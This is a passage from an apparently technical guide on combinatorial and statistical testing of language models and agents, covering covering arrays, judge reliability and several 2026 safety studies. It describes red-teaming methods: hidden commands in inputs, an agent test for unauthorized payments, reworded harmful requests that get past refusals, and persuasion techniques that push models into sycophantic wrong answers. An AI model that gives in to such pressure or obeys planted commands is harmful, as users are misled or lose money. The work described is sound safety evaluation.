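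If all 210 runs pass, the tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, any pair that causes a failure in at least 20% of runs wherever it appears. This holds for all 405 pairs at once because any such pair would appear in at least one test, and 14 runs of that test would include a failure more than 95% of the time. A pair that causes a failure in only 5% of runs, and appears in only one test, would go undetected about half the time.

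### The same input again or new surroundings

The tester can raise the index, λ, by building a larger array in which every pair appears in at least 14 tests, instead of running the same 15 tests repeatedly. Calbert and Dougherty (2022), in *Upper Bounds for Covering Arrays of Higher Index*, recommend a higher index for systems whose output varies. An array of index λ needs at least λ × vᵗ tests, which is 126 for pairs of three-level factors and an index of 14.

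The 27-test orthogonal array for the running example, which has index 3, comes close to this limit. Five copies contain every pair 15 times and use 135 tests and 8.6 million tokens, instead of 210 tests and 13.4 million tokens. The 15-test array is less efficient because it contains some pairs more often than others, and repeating it multiplies the imbalance. The tester can also shift the levels of every factor by a random amount before each copy (English becomes Chinese, Chinese becomes Swahili, and Swahili becomes English). This keeps the counts equal but changes which other levels appear with each pair. Like the original table, this method works only without constraints.

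The saving grows with the number of factors. Calbert and Dougherty prove that, for a fixed strength and number of levels, the minimum size grows in proportion to log k + λ, whereas repeating an array λ times multiplies its size by λ. In their example, with 2,000 factors of seven levels and strength 6, increasing the index from 1 to 10 makes every combination appear ten times as often and raises the guaranteed maximum by 52%, from 5.96 million tests to 9.07 million.

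Changing the surroundings for each run also helps catch a failure that depends on the rest of the input. Suppose a hidden command always works in a fifth of surroundings and never in the others. Fourteen runs of one input then have only a 20% chance of catching it, while single runs of 14 inputs with independently chosen surroundings have a 96% chance. If the command instead works 20% of the time in all surroundings, both plans have a 96% chance. In intermediate cases, new surroundings are better on average. If the failure rate in one input's surroundings is q, the chance that n runs of that input all miss the failure is (1 − q)ⁿ. This function is convex, so its average over different failure rates is never less than its value at the average rate, which is the chance of a miss with new surroundings each time.

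Results on easy questions support this. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 136 families of four closely related prompts, on tasks such as counting the objects in a picture. They ran each prompt six times on each of 18 models and estimated how often a model would succeed on every try. The table gives percentages for four of the models.

| Model | One try | Four tries at the same prompt | Four tries at each prompt in a family |
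|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 97.5 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 95.6 | 85.8 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 93.8 | 80.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 91.5 | 73.7 |

The top five models scored 96–98% on a single try but averaged 85.8% when all 16 tries had to succeed. Across the 18 models, about half the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed every time, so a tester could have found those failures by running each prompt once.

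The last column covers 16 tries instead of four, which explains part of its drop. But four tries are also more likely to include a failure when the tester spreads them over a family of related prompts. For Gemini 4 Carbon, four tries at one prompt included a failure 6% of the time. One try at each of the four prompts would include a failure about 16% of the time if failures on related prompts were independent, and Kelly and colleagues found them only weakly related. The gap may be smaller in other tests, because they kept only prompts that had made at least one earlier model fail. None of the prompts tested safety, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images.

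When failures occur partly by chance, covering arrays also lose much of their advantage over random tests. A random test contains a given pair one time in nine, so if the pair causes a failure a fifth of the time, each random test has a 1 in 45 chance of revealing it. With 135 random tests, the failure is missed 4.8% of the time, compared with 3.5% for five runs of the 27-test array. With 210 random tests, it is missed 0.9% of the time, compared with 4.4% for 14 runs of the 15-test array (also 210 tests) if the pair appears in only one of the array's tests.

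Repeating an identical input is still the right choice for questions about that input, such as how often a known failure occurs or whether a fix has worked. It may also take less work when inputs are hard to prepare, as in the payment test with its scanned invoice and Swahili message. Bhardwaj warns that some providers store replies and return them for identical inputs, so the tester should check that each repeated run generates a new reply.

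### Pass, fail or inconclusive

Bhardwaj's framework, AgentAssay, adds a third verdict, inconclusive, to the usual pass and fail. The tester chooses the lowest acceptable pass rate and calculates a 95% confidence interval for the agent's pass rate from repeated runs. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above the threshold, fails if the whole interval is below it, and otherwise gets an inconclusive verdict. With a threshold of 85%, an agent that passes 45 of 50 runs gets an inconclusive verdict, because the interval extends from about 79% to 96%. An agent that passes 180 of 200 runs has the same 90% pass rate but gets a pass, because its narrower interval starts just above 85%.

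Safety evaluations may need much stricter thresholds. By the same formula, an agent needs 381 runs without a failure to pass at a 99% threshold. Fourteen clean runs would be inconclusive at any threshold above 78%.

AgentAssay can also decide after each run whether to continue, using a method that the statistician Abraham Wald developed. To apply it to a safety test, the tester might choose two failure rates to tell apart, say 1% and 20%, and keep a score that starts at 1:

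- A clean run multiplies the score by 0.80/0.99, or about 0.81, because a clean run is that much less likely at the higher failure rate.
- A failure multiplies it by 0.20/0.01 = 20.
- If the tester accepts a 5% risk of error in each direction, the test passes when the score falls to 1/19 and fails when it reaches 19.

The test passes after 14 clean runs in a row. A failure on the first run ends the test. If a single failure occurs later, the test can still pass after a total of 28 clean runs, provided there is no second failure. This tolerance is useful when a judge raises occasional false alarms.

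In Bhardwaj's experiments, Wald's method stopped after 22 runs on average, compared with 100 for a fixed plan. But the agents passed every run, so the experiments do not show how well the method works when an agent sometimes fails.

### False alarms and missed failures

Suppose the judge wrongly fails 1% of safe replies. A perfectly safe model would then get about two false failures in the 210 runs, and would have only a 12% chance of passing every run. But a person can read the few replies that the judge failed.

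Missed failures do more damage than false alarms, because nobody normally rereads a reply that passed. If the judge misses 30% of unsafe replies at random, a trigger that causes a failure in 20% of runs produces a reported failure in only 14%. Fourteen runs then have an 88% chance of catching it, instead of 96%. Six more runs would raise the chance to 95%.

A model judge's errors are unlikely to be this random, however. Replies to the same input tend to resemble each other, so a judge that misses one may miss them all. If the judge always misses 30% of the kinds of failure and always recognises the rest, 14 runs have a 67% chance of catching a failure of unknown kind, and more runs can't raise that above 70%. If a tester initially thinks there is a 50% chance that such a trigger exists, 14 runs with no reported failure should lower that to 4% with a perfect judge, but only to 25% with this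 one.

Testers can estimate the judge's miss rate by giving it replies that people have already found unsafe. If it flags all of 59 such replies, testers can be 95% confident that it flags at least 95% of replies like them. This is worth doing separately for important levels, because a judge that misses more unsafe replies in Swahili than in English could make the tested model look safer in Swahili.

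### How the judge's instructions change the result

*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) tests how much the result depends on the wording of the judge's instructions. Six models replied once to each of 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark. A single judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then classified every reply under 12 sets of instructions, making 28,812 judgments in total.

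The instructions all used the same definition of harm but varied in two ways. Half called for a separate assessment of each claim in the reply, and half called for one overall assessment. Half described the judge as an expert in AI safety, and half described only the task. Zhang wrote three versions of each of the four combinations to see what effect rewording alone would have.

| Tested model | Lowest harmful rate (%) | Highest harmful rate (%) | Largest change from rewording alone (points) |
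|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3 | 37.5 | 20.1 |
| GLM-5 | 7.9 | 26.6 | 14.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8 | 21.9 | 13.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9 | 17.7 | 10.7 |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2 | 5.2 | 2.1 |

The measured rate for DeepSeek V3 changed by 24.2 percentage points, although its replies stayed the same. Most of the change came from rewording rather than from the choice of structure or role. The ranking of models with similar rates, such as GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, also depended on the wording.

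Much of the movement came from copyright requests, whose harmful rate moved by 39.6 points. No other category moved by more than 5.4. Disagreement about copyright requests is less surprising, because whether a paraphrase of a protected text is harmful is a matter of interpretation. Still, a change of 5 points is large for a model that fails around 1% of the time, as GPT-5.5 does in the easier conditions of the inbox experiment.

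Zhang had no human verdicts to compare with, so the study shows that different instructions lead to different verdicts, but not which instructions are best. A tester should at least choose the wording before seeing any results and publish it with the results. The tester can also judge the stored replies again with a second wording, without rerunning the tested model, and have people settle the cases where the two verdicts differ.

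### Verdicts without a model judge

Some tests don't need a model judge. In the summary test described earlier, the tester can invent the home addresses in the mailbox, and a short program can search the summary for them. In the payment test, a program can check the record of tool calls for an unauthorized payment. Bhardwaj recommends such rules wherever possible because a model judge adds its own errors to the agent's. But rules can also miss failures. A summary that says "the blue house opposite the school" reveals where someone lives without containing the address, and no simple rule can decide whether medical advice is dangerous.

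A *metamorphic check* compares the replies to two related inputs, so the tester does not need to know the right answer to either. For example, reordering retrieved documents should not change the facts in an agent's answer. In the earlier payment example, the assistant should make the same decision whatever order the four documents are in. If it pays in one order and refuses in another, at least one decision is wrong.

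These checks cannot detect a model that is wrong every time. They also need care when outputs vary, because a model that pays in 20% of runs, whatever the order, gives different results in 32% of pairs of single runs. This inconsistency is a real fault, but the order did not cause it. Two rows of a covering array usually differ in many factors, so for each row the tester has to add a partner that differs in only one factor, which must not affect the right answer.

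### Testing what developers have documented

A judge also needs a standard to apply. Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, took theirs from the system cards of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the documents in which developers describe a model's behaviour and safety tests. Their method works as follows:

1. Extract the safety claims. Software found 178 candidate statements, and three researchers accepted 56 of them as claims.
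2. Keep the claims that prompts can test. There were 29. Most of the others concerned internal processes or evaluations that an outsider cannot repeat.
3. Match each claim to harmful requests that test it. Of the 29 claims, 17 matched at least one of 97 requests from SORRY-Bench, an existing benchmark.
4. Decide whether answering a harmful request would contradict the claim. It would not contradict a statement that the model occasionally complies with extreme misuse, for example. Eleven claims qualified, and nine of them had matching requests.
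5. Reword the requests and look for versions that a model answers after refusing the original. The researchers produced 1,836 versions by replacing words, paraphrasing, changing which social group a request mentions, and similar edits.
6. Have people check every apparent failure.

Three judge models, deciding by majority vote, flagged 312 cases in which a model refused the original request but answered a reworded one. The researchers confirmed only 19 of these, or 6%. In 159 cases the reworded request no longer asked for the same harm. In 135 cases it did or might have asked for the same harm, but in 94 of those the model had not really complied.

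Rerunning the tests did not expose these errors. When Moshood and colleagues repeated the 312 apparent failures four more times, the judges again labelled about 80% of the replies as compliance. Checking the inputs in advance would not have revealed the scale of the problem either. In a sample of 150 reworded requests, 89% kept the harmful intent of the original, but only 28% of the requests behind the apparent failures clearly did. Searching for failures tends to select faulty tests, so a person should check both the input and the reply when a test fails.

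The 19 confirmed failures contradicted six of the nine claims, though some of the matches are debatable. In one case, Claude Opus 4.8 refused to list slurs against one ethnic group but listed slurs against another. This was counted as contradicting the system card's claim that the model's tendency to abstain did not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs, but that claim came from a discussion of a question-answering benchmark. The researchers themselves agreed only moderately on which claims a harmful answer would contradict.

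The method reduces the harm from false alarms but not from missed failures, because people reviewed only the cases the judges flagged. It also reveals gaps in a test set. Twelve of the 29 testable claims had no matching request, and a tester could use such claims to choose new operator instructions or types of request for the input model.

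## Finding which combination caused a failure

To fix a failure, the developer needs to know which of the test's conditions caused it. Suppose one test of the running example fails. The operator's instruction gives only a role, and the input is 200,000 tokens of Chinese text with five earlier turns. The critical passage is in an email in the middle of the input and contradicts the user, who has asked indirectly for a summary. The test sets ten factors, so it contains 45 pairs of levels, any of which might have caused the failure.

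### Clearing suspects with passed tests

If the trigger is a single pair and every test containing it fails, then any pair that appears in a passing test is not the trigger.

The failed test is one of the 27 in the orthogonal array described earlier, which contains every pair exactly three times. If the trigger is a 200,000-token input with the passage in the middle, three of the 27 tests fail. The 24 passes rule out 39 of the 45 suspect pairs. The other six remain because the three failed tests share four levels (200,000 tokens, the middle, a role-only instruction and Chinese), which form six pairs. Running the same 27 tests again would not show which of the six is the trigger.

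Follow-up tests can identify which combination caused a failure. The tester starts from the failed test and changes one factor at a time, for example switching the language from Chinese to English. Language is part of the trigger if the new test passes, but not if it still fails. The earlier passing tests have left only four factors in question, so the tester needs four follow-up tests instead of ten.

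This procedure can still give misleading results. The new level may complete a different trigger, in which case the test still fails and the changed factor appears irrelevant. If the failed test contains two triggers with no level in common, no single change will make it pass, and all ten factors will appear irrelevant. The trigger may also need three conditions. Of the 120 triples in the failed test, 98 appear in none of the other 26 tests, so no passing test can rule them out.

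With a language model, each follow-up test also needs repeated runs. If the trigger causes a failure in a fifth of runs, the tester needs 14 runs without a failure before treating a changed test as a pass. Testing ten changes can therefore take up to 140 runs.

### Masking

Masking, in which one part of a test hides a failure that another part would cause, can lead a tester to rule out the pair responsible. Suppose the model refuses one of the three tests above because of its urgent phrasing, and the tester records the refusal as a pass. Only two tests have now failed. Every pair appears in three tests, so every pair appears in at least one test recorded as a pass. The tester would rule them all out and wrongly conclude that the trigger needs at least three conditions. Recording the refusal as "no result" avoids this mistake, because the test then does not count as evidence for or against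 any pair.

Constraints cause a kind of masking that no choice of tests can remove. *Constrained Detecting Arrays* (Jin, Shi and Tsuchiya, 2021) gives the example of a shopping app that accepts gift cards only for domestic orders with same-day delivery. The pairs "gift card, domestic" and "gift card, same-day" therefore always occur together, so no set of valid tests can show which one is faulty.

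Their formal definition is broader. A set of combinations *masks* another combination if every valid test that contains that other combination also contains a member of the set. In the app, every $50 order paid by gift card is also domestic and same-day. If "domestic, same-day" causes a failure, the tester cannot tell from tests whether "$50, gift card" would cause one too, and has to look for other evidence, such as the program's code or, for an AI agent, its record of tool calls.

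### Arrays that identify the cause

A *locating array* is a covering array in which no two combinations appear in exactly the same set of tests. If only one combination triggers failures, the set of failed tests identifies it. *Using simulated annealing for locating array construction* (Konishi, Kojima and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a printer with four settings and 24 possible tests. Six tests cover every pair of setting values, and a set of ten also locates a single faulty pair.

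| Test | Layout | Paper | Colour | Sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | portrait | A4 | yes | one |
| 2 | portrait | A4 | yes | two, long edge |
| 3 | portrait | A4 | no | two, short edge |
| 4 | portrait | A5 | no | one |
| 5 | portrait | A5 | no | two, long edge |
| 6 | landscape | A4 | yes | one |
| 7 | landscape | A4 | yes | two, short edge |
| 8 | landscape | A4 | no | two, long edge |
| 9 | landscape | A5 | yes | one |
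| 10 | landscape | A5 | no | two, short edge |

If tests 4, 5 and 10 fail, the trigger must be A5 paper without colour, because no other pair appears in exactly those tests. The six-test covering array is less informative. One of its tests prints in portrait on A5 without colour, double-sided along the long edge. If only that test fails, any of four pairs could be responsible.

The guarantee holds only if there is at most one trigger. Suppose that portrait fails both with short-edge printing (test 3) and with A5 (tests 4 and 5). Tests 3, 4 and 5 then fail, which is the same pattern that portrait without colour would produce. A tester who looked up the pattern would wrongly identify portrait without colour as the cause and miss the two pairs that caused the failures.

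A *detecting array* protects against this error. For one trigger, it requires that for any two different combinations, some test contains the first without the second. For up to d triggers, it requires that for any combination and any d others, some test contains that combination and none of the d others. The tester then identifies as a trigger every combination that appears in at least one failed test and in no passed test. Jin and colleagues show that this rule gives the right answer, except for combinations that constraints mask, when outcomes are deterministic, there are no more than d triggers, and each trigger has the assumed number of conditions. With more than d triggers, the rule still finds every trigger but may also include combinations that don't cause failures. If a trigger has more conditions than assumed, it may not appear in any test.

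Locating and detecting arrays both need more tests than a covering array. For the shopping app, which has 72 possible tests when its constraints are ignored, Jin and colleagues give a covering array of 13 tests, a locating array of 19 and a detecting array of 24.

For the ten three-level factors in the running example, 14 tests can cover every pair, but a locating array needs at least 18. Konishi and colleagues quote a general formula that gives this minimum, which can also be derived by counting pairs. N tests contain 45N pairs, including repeats. Two pairs that appeared only in the same test would be indistinguishable, so at most N of the 405 different pairs can appear only once. The others appear at least twice, so 45N must be at least N + 2 × (405 − N), which means N is at least 18.

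A tester who already covers triples needs no extra tests to identify a single faulty pair. For example, an array of strength 3 must include a test with 200,000 tokens, the middle and English, which contains the pair "200,000 tokens, middle" but not the pair "200,000 tokens, Chinese". The same argument works for any two pairs, so without constraints the 45-test array for triples is also a detecting array for one faulty pair.

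Finding two triggers at once is much harder than finding one. With 20 three-level factors, there are 1,710 pairs of factor levels and 1,461,195 possible sets of two such pairs. According to *Faster Location in Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Dougherty, Green and Kim, 2023), checking that no two of these sets give the same results takes more than a trillion comparisons. The paper's algorithm avoids many of these comparisons and built locating arrays for two triggers in some systems.

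Dougherty and colleagues also allow for noisy results by requiring any two candidates to differ in at least a chosen number of tests, which they call the separation. With a separation of three, the true cause still matches the results best when one result is wrong. This is not enough for a trigger that only occasionally causes a failure, like GPT-5.5's in the inbox experiment, because most of the tests containing it would pass.

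### Estimating effects

When failures occur partly by chance, a tester can instead estimate how much each condition changes the failure rate. For factors with two levels, coded as −1 and +1, the usual model is

y = β₀ + Σ βᵢxᵢ + Σ βᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ,

where y is the failure rate, xᵢ is the level of factor i, and the second sum runs over all pairs of factors. The coefficient βᵢ gives the *main effect* of factor i: changing it from −1 to +1 raises the rate by 2βᵢ on average. The coefficient βᵢⱼ measures the statistical interaction between factors i and j. Many studies replace y with the logarithm of the odds (the chance of failure divided by the chance of no failure), because the model could otherwise predict rates below 0% or above 100%.

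Too few tests make it impossible to separate different effects. The four-test covering array for length, place and language is a *half-fraction*, meaning half of the eight possible tests. The table below compares two invented explanations that these tests cannot separate. In the first, a long input with the passage at the end fails 60% of the time, and every other input fails 20% of the time. In the second, a long input, a passage at the end and English each add 20 percentage points to a failure rate that starts at zero.

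| Length | Place | Language | In the half-fraction? | Interaction explanation (%) | Additive explanation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| short | beginning | English | yes | 20 | 20 |
| short | end | Swahili | yes | 20 | 20 |
| long | beginning | Swahili | yes | 20 | 20 |
| long | end | English | yes | 60 | 60 |
| short | beginning | Swahili | no | 20 | 0 |
| short | end | English | no | 20 | 40 |
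| long | beginning | English | no | 20 | 40 |
| long | end | Swahili | no | 60 | 40 |

The two explanations predict the same results for all four tests in the half-fraction, so repeating the tests cannot show which is right. In these tests, the code for language always equals minus the product of the codes for length and place, so the data cannot separate the effect of language from the interaction between length and place. Statisticians call this *aliasing*. It also explains why six suspects remained after the 27 tests, because length and place together determine the operator instruction and the language in that table.

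### Why small covering arrays estimate badly

If a pair of levels causes a failure whenever it appears, one test containing that pair is enough to detect the failure. But estimating effects requires at least as many different tests as there are unknowns. The running example has 201 unknowns, which are the average, two main-effect coefficients for each of the 10 three-level factors, and four interaction coefficients for each of the 45 pairs of factors (1 + 20 + 180). The 14-test array has too few tests to estimate the average and the 20 main-effect coefficients, and the 45-test array has far too few to estimate all 201 unknowns.

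Small arrays also repeat pairs unevenly. Dougherty and colleagues print a seven-test array that covers all 420 pairs of levels for 15 two-level factors. It contains 165 of the pairs once, 195 twice and 60 three times. When a pair appears in only one test, its effect is hard to separate from the effects of the other levels in that test.

Estimating an interaction also takes many runs. Suppose a tester crosses two conditions and runs each of the four combinations 100 times, with failure rates around 10%. The estimated interaction (the effect of one condition when the other is present, minus its effect when the other is absent) has a standard error of 6 percentage points. It therefore makes sense to narrow down the suspected factors first. If four factors remain and the tester keeps two levels of each, 16 tests cover every combination and no effects are aliased.

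### Manipulative phrasing

Three studies from 2026 were able to cross all their conditions because they had only a few. In January, An, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?*, tested whether manipulative phrasing makes models agree with a user who suggests a wrong answer. The system prompt asked the model either to put accuracy first or to please the user. The user's message could also include any of four kinds of pressure:

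- demanding obedience
- belittling the model
- making approval conditional on the desired answer
- denying reality, by insisting that the model accept the user's version of the facts

This gave 2 × 2⁴ = 32 conditions, which the researchers ran on six models with about 30,000 multiple-choice questions. The table shows coefficients for the log odds of accepting the wrong answer. Switching on a factor with coefficient β multiplies the odds by e^(2β).

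| Model | Pleasing system prompt | Reality denial | Interaction of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +1.13 | +2.34 | −0.26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.59 | +0.10 | −0.54 |
| Qwen3-Max | +0.35 | +0.25 | −0.57 |
| Qwen3-32B | +0.81 | +0.63 | +0.04 |
| Qwen3-14B | +0.85 | +0.61 | +0.14 |
| Qwen3-8B | +0.82 | +0.79 | −0.14 |

Reality denial multiplied GPT-5's odds of giving in by about 109. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, its average effect was close to zero because the direction of the effect depended on the system prompt. Reality denial multiplied the odds by 3.6 when the system prompt put accuracy first, and by 0.42 when it asked the model to please the user. Because of this interaction, a tester who looked only at main effects would have dismissed reality denial for this model.

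For the three smaller Qwen models, no interaction between the system prompt and any kind of pressure was statistically significant for this outcome. An and colleagues did not estimate interactions among the four kinds of pressure, although their 32 conditions would have allowed them to. The study therefore does not show whether, for example, belittling the model makes reality denial more effective.

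### Beliefs about cancer treatment

In November, Kouzy, Vinjamuri and colleagues used a 2 × 2 × 2 design (*Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries*, 2026). The user asked about a standard or an alternative treatment, took a positive or a negative view of it, and sent the same five messages either in one conversation or as separate prompts. GPT-5-mini judged 1,272 sets of replies from 14 models, and the table gives the percentage it rated unsafe.

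| | User favours the treatment | User doubts it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard treatment | 8.7 | 13.4 |
| Alternative treatment | 15.4 | 1.6 |

Changing only the treatment raises the rate by 6.7 points from the top-left cell, and changing only the user's view raises it by 4.7 points. If these effects added up, changing both would give a rate of about 20%. The actual rate is 1.6%, because a user who doubts an unproven treatment is right. The appropriate reply depends on the combination, as in the question about drinking bleach.

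Kouzy and colleagues report this interaction as their main result, under another name. The unsafe rate is 14.4% for users whose view conflicts with the medical evidence and 5.1% for users whose view agrees with it, a difference of 9.3 points. By contrast, the average rates for the two types of treatment differ by less than 3 points, and the rates for positive and negative views differ by less than 5.

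Whether the format interacts with the user's belief depends on how the effect is measured. With separate prompts, a mistaken belief raised the unsafe rate from 8.2% to 21.2%, or 13 points. In one conversation, it raised the rate from 2.2% to 8.1%, or 6 points. Measured by odds, the effect was larger in conversation, where the mistaken belief multiplied the odds by about 4, compared with about 3 for separate prompts. The researchers found no significant interaction on the odds scale. A tester should choose the scale before seeing the results. Percentage points are more useful for estimating how many users receive unsafe advice.

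Changing the format also affected whether the messages made sense. One message thanks the model for its advice, which makes little sense as a separate prompt. Kouzy and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of the apparent safety benefit of conversation.

### System prompts and willingness to refuse

The third study, also from November, is *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026). It crossed eight kinds of system prompt, such as "answer first" or "refuse first", with three levels of clarity. Gupta and Tanwisuth wrote three versions of each combination, making 72 prompts, and collected 2.4 million replies from 13 models.

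A model might refuse more harmful requests either because it is better at telling them apart from harmless ones or because it is less reluctant to refuse in general. Let H be the share of harmful requests the model refuses, F the share of harmless requests it refuses, and z the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Then d′ = z(H) − z(F) measures how well the model tells the requests apart, and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)] measures its reluctance to refuse. A model that refuses more of both kinds of request has a lower c but not necessarily a higher d′.

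The system prompt mainly changed c. The kind of prompt accounted for 29% of the variation in c that the other factors left unexplained, but only 8% of the corresponding variation in d′. The prompt's clarity accounted for 19% and 1% respectively, and its effect on d′ was not statistically significant. As the prompts became clearer, average c fell from 0.51 to 0.36. Clearer instructions therefore made models refuse more (lower c) without reliably improving their judgement (d′). A tester who recorded only unsafe replies would have mistaken the extra refusals for better safety.

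Gupta and Tanwisuth estimated only main effects for c and d′. But when they sorted replies into six types, including clarifying questions and safe alternatives, they found that the effect of clarity on the mix of types depended on the kind of prompt. The test statistic for this interaction was about twice as large as the one for clarity alone, and about a ninth of the one for the kind of prompt. With so many replies, though, even a tiny interaction would be statistically significant. The results for the newest models are less certain, because GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered only 28–30 requests per prompt in the refusal analysis.

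### Fifteen prompt components in 21 runs

When there are too many conditions to test in every combination, a tester can screen them for main effects. Xie, Lekivetz and Deng (2026) did this in *TCARD* for 15 optional instructions in a prompt for school mathematics problems, such as "think step by step" or "organise the information in a table". Each prompt contained exactly three of them, so 455 prompts were possible. The researchers compared several ways of choosing 21 and ran every chosen prompt on the same 200 problems with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model.

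The method is designed to use each instruction equally often and each pair about equally often, so that the estimates are similarly precise. The largest standard error was 1.2 to 1.4 times the smallest in the three main designs, and 2.9 times the smallest with 21 random prompts.

The instructions to set up equations and to draw a table stood out as harmful. Xie and colleagues then tested each design's predictions on new problems. For eight of nine designs, the three instructions with the worst estimates lowered accuracy by 4 to 7 points. Helpful instructions were much harder to find. The best design's top three raised accuracy by only 1.8 points, with a standard error of 1.6. The random design did about as well as one of the main designs.

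This approach cannot find failures that occur only when two instructions appear together. Each prompt contains three pairs of instructions, so 21 prompts cover at most 63 of the 105 possible pairs. The experiment could not detect a harmful interaction in any of the remaining pairs, of which there are at least 42. It also measured mathematical accuracy instead of safety, and safety failures may be much rarer than wrong answers.

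### Predicting untested combinations

*TESTIFAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) presents a tool that uses tests of one or two changes to predict the effect of three or four. In the simplest case, it assumes that the changes act independently. If a classifier is right 90% of the time on blurred images, 80% on darkened ones and 70% on rotated ones, it should be right 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4% of the time when all three changes are combined. The tool can check this assumption by comparing the measured accuracy for a pair of changes with the product of their individual accuracies. Where changes do not act independently, it makes predictions with a set of decision trees trained on the results for single changes and pairs.

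Three kinds of change at six levels each, including "none", give 216 tests. The tool runs the 91 tests with at most two changes and predicts the results of the other 125. In experiments on four image tasks and one text task, Arif and colleagues report an overall error below 7%, although the error reached 10.9 points for one model when all three changes were strong. Prediction reduced the number of model runs by at least 58%.

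TestifAI predicted the average accuracy of classifiers. For a language model that acts unsafely in 1% of runs, an error of several percentage points would be larger than the entire failure rate. Arif and colleagues also warn that predictions may be wrong when three changes have a joint effect that tests of pairs do not reveal. The experiments with conflicting instructions suggest that this can happen in language models, since results for two-way conflicts were often a poor guide to conflicts among three or five instructions. Running some of the three-way tests improved TestifAI's predictions, and a tester would need such tests anyway to check whether pairwise results predict three-way results.

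## What a test set covers and what a pass shows

A tester has to know which combinations the tests contain before predicting the results of untested ones. *Combinatorial coverage* is the share of all t-way combinations that a test set contains, excluding combinations that break a constraint.

### Coverage of an existing test set

The table describes four items from an invented benchmark, using four factors with two levels each.

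| Item | Length | Place | Language | Phrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | short | beginning | English | neutral |
| 2 | short | end | English | urgent |
| 3 | long | end | English | neutral |
| 4 | long | beginning | Swahili | neutral |

The six pairs of factors have four pairs of levels each, or 24 in total. The items contain all four for length and place, and three of the four for every other pair of factors, so they cover 19 of the 24 pairs of levels (79%). They cover 16 of the 32 triples (50%).

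A stricter measure counts only the pairs of factors for which every combination of their levels appears. Here that is one in six pairs, or 17%. People call both figures coverage, so testers need to say which one they are reporting.

Two more items would supply the five missing pairs: a short, urgent Swahili input with the passage at the end, and a long, urgent input with the passage at the beginning. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei suggest extending existing test sets in this way in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*. The calculation requires only a label for every factor of every item, so it can be done without running the system. For LongSafety's 1,543 samples, a program could measure the length of each document, but a person or a model would have to find the sensitive passage and record its position.

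A large number of tests does not guarantee full coverage, even of pairs. NIST first developed these coverage measurements for a set of 7,489 tests of spacecraft software, which engineers had chosen by judgement to check normal operation, faults and performance. The software had 82 variables, most of them with two values. The tests included every combination of values for 82% of the 3,321 pairs of variables, leaving about 600 pairs with at least one combination untested. A pairwise array for these variables would need at least 36 tests, because two of the variables have six values each, but far fewer than 7,489.

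### Combinations that occur in use

A test set can cover many combinations that never occur in practice and still miss some that users send every day. *Set-difference coverage* is the share of different t-way combinations in real inputs that the tests miss. Despite the name, lower is better, and 0 means that the tests include every t-way combination seen in use. NIST's *Combinatorial Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, a project with Virginia Tech, develops measures of this kind to check that tests cover real conditions.

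Suppose the users in the small example send only two kinds of input. One is short, neutral and in Swahili, with the passage at the beginning. The other is long, urgent and in English, with the passage at the end. Together they contain 12 pairs of levels, and the four benchmark items include all but two of them ("short, Swahili" and "long, urgent"). Set-difference coverage is 2/12, or 17%, but every real input includes an untested pair because each kind contains one of the two. The share of real inputs with an untested combination is therefore worth reporting alongside the share of untested combinations.

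*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus et al., 2022) applied the measure to an image classifier trained on 9,000 upright images of handwritten digits and tested on rotated ones. Four factors described each image: the digit, whether it contains a closed loop, how dense the ink is, and the image's region on a map that another network had learned from upright digits. At a rotation of 45°, the classifier was right on 49% of the 8,317 images whose pairs of factor values had all appeared in training, and on 18% of the 1,683 images with at least one new pair.

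The overall score was much less informative. As rotation increased from 15° to 90°, accuracy fell from 95% to 17%, but the share of new pairs in the rotated images stayed between 5% and 10%. The choice of factors also mattered. Without the map region, Cody and colleagues found no correlation between coverage and error. Rotation hardly changes the other three factors, so a tester who used only those would have concluded that the rotated images contained nothing new.

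### ASTRAL's coverage grid

Coverage can also guide the writing of safety tests. Ugarte, Valle and colleagues (2025), in *ASTRAL*, built a grid from three factors:

- 14 safety categories, such as animal abuse, self-harm, privacy violation and terrorism
- six writing styles: slang, uncommon dialects, technical terms, role-play, misspellings and questions
- five persuasion techniques: evidence, expert endorsement, endorsement by an authority, false claims and logical appeals

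The grid has 14 × 6 × 5 = 420 cells. GPT-3.5 wrote three prompts for each cell, making 1,260 tests. The evaluation used the full grid, but the tool can also select a smaller set that covers every pair of values, which would take at least 84 tests.

To write the prompts, GPT-3.5 could draw on 20 prompts per category that had already led a model to give an unsafe reply. Its input also included three examples of each style and technique, and in one version of the tool it could search the web for recent news. GPT-3.5 then labelled each reply safe, unsafe or unknown.

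For comparison, Ugarte and colleagues drew 90 prompts at random from each category of BeaverTails, an existing dataset, for a total of 1,260. They ran both sets on seven models. For five of the models, at least two of ASTRAL's three versions produced more than twice as many unsafe replies as the random prompts. The best version produced 22% more for Llama 3 and 31% more for Vicuna.

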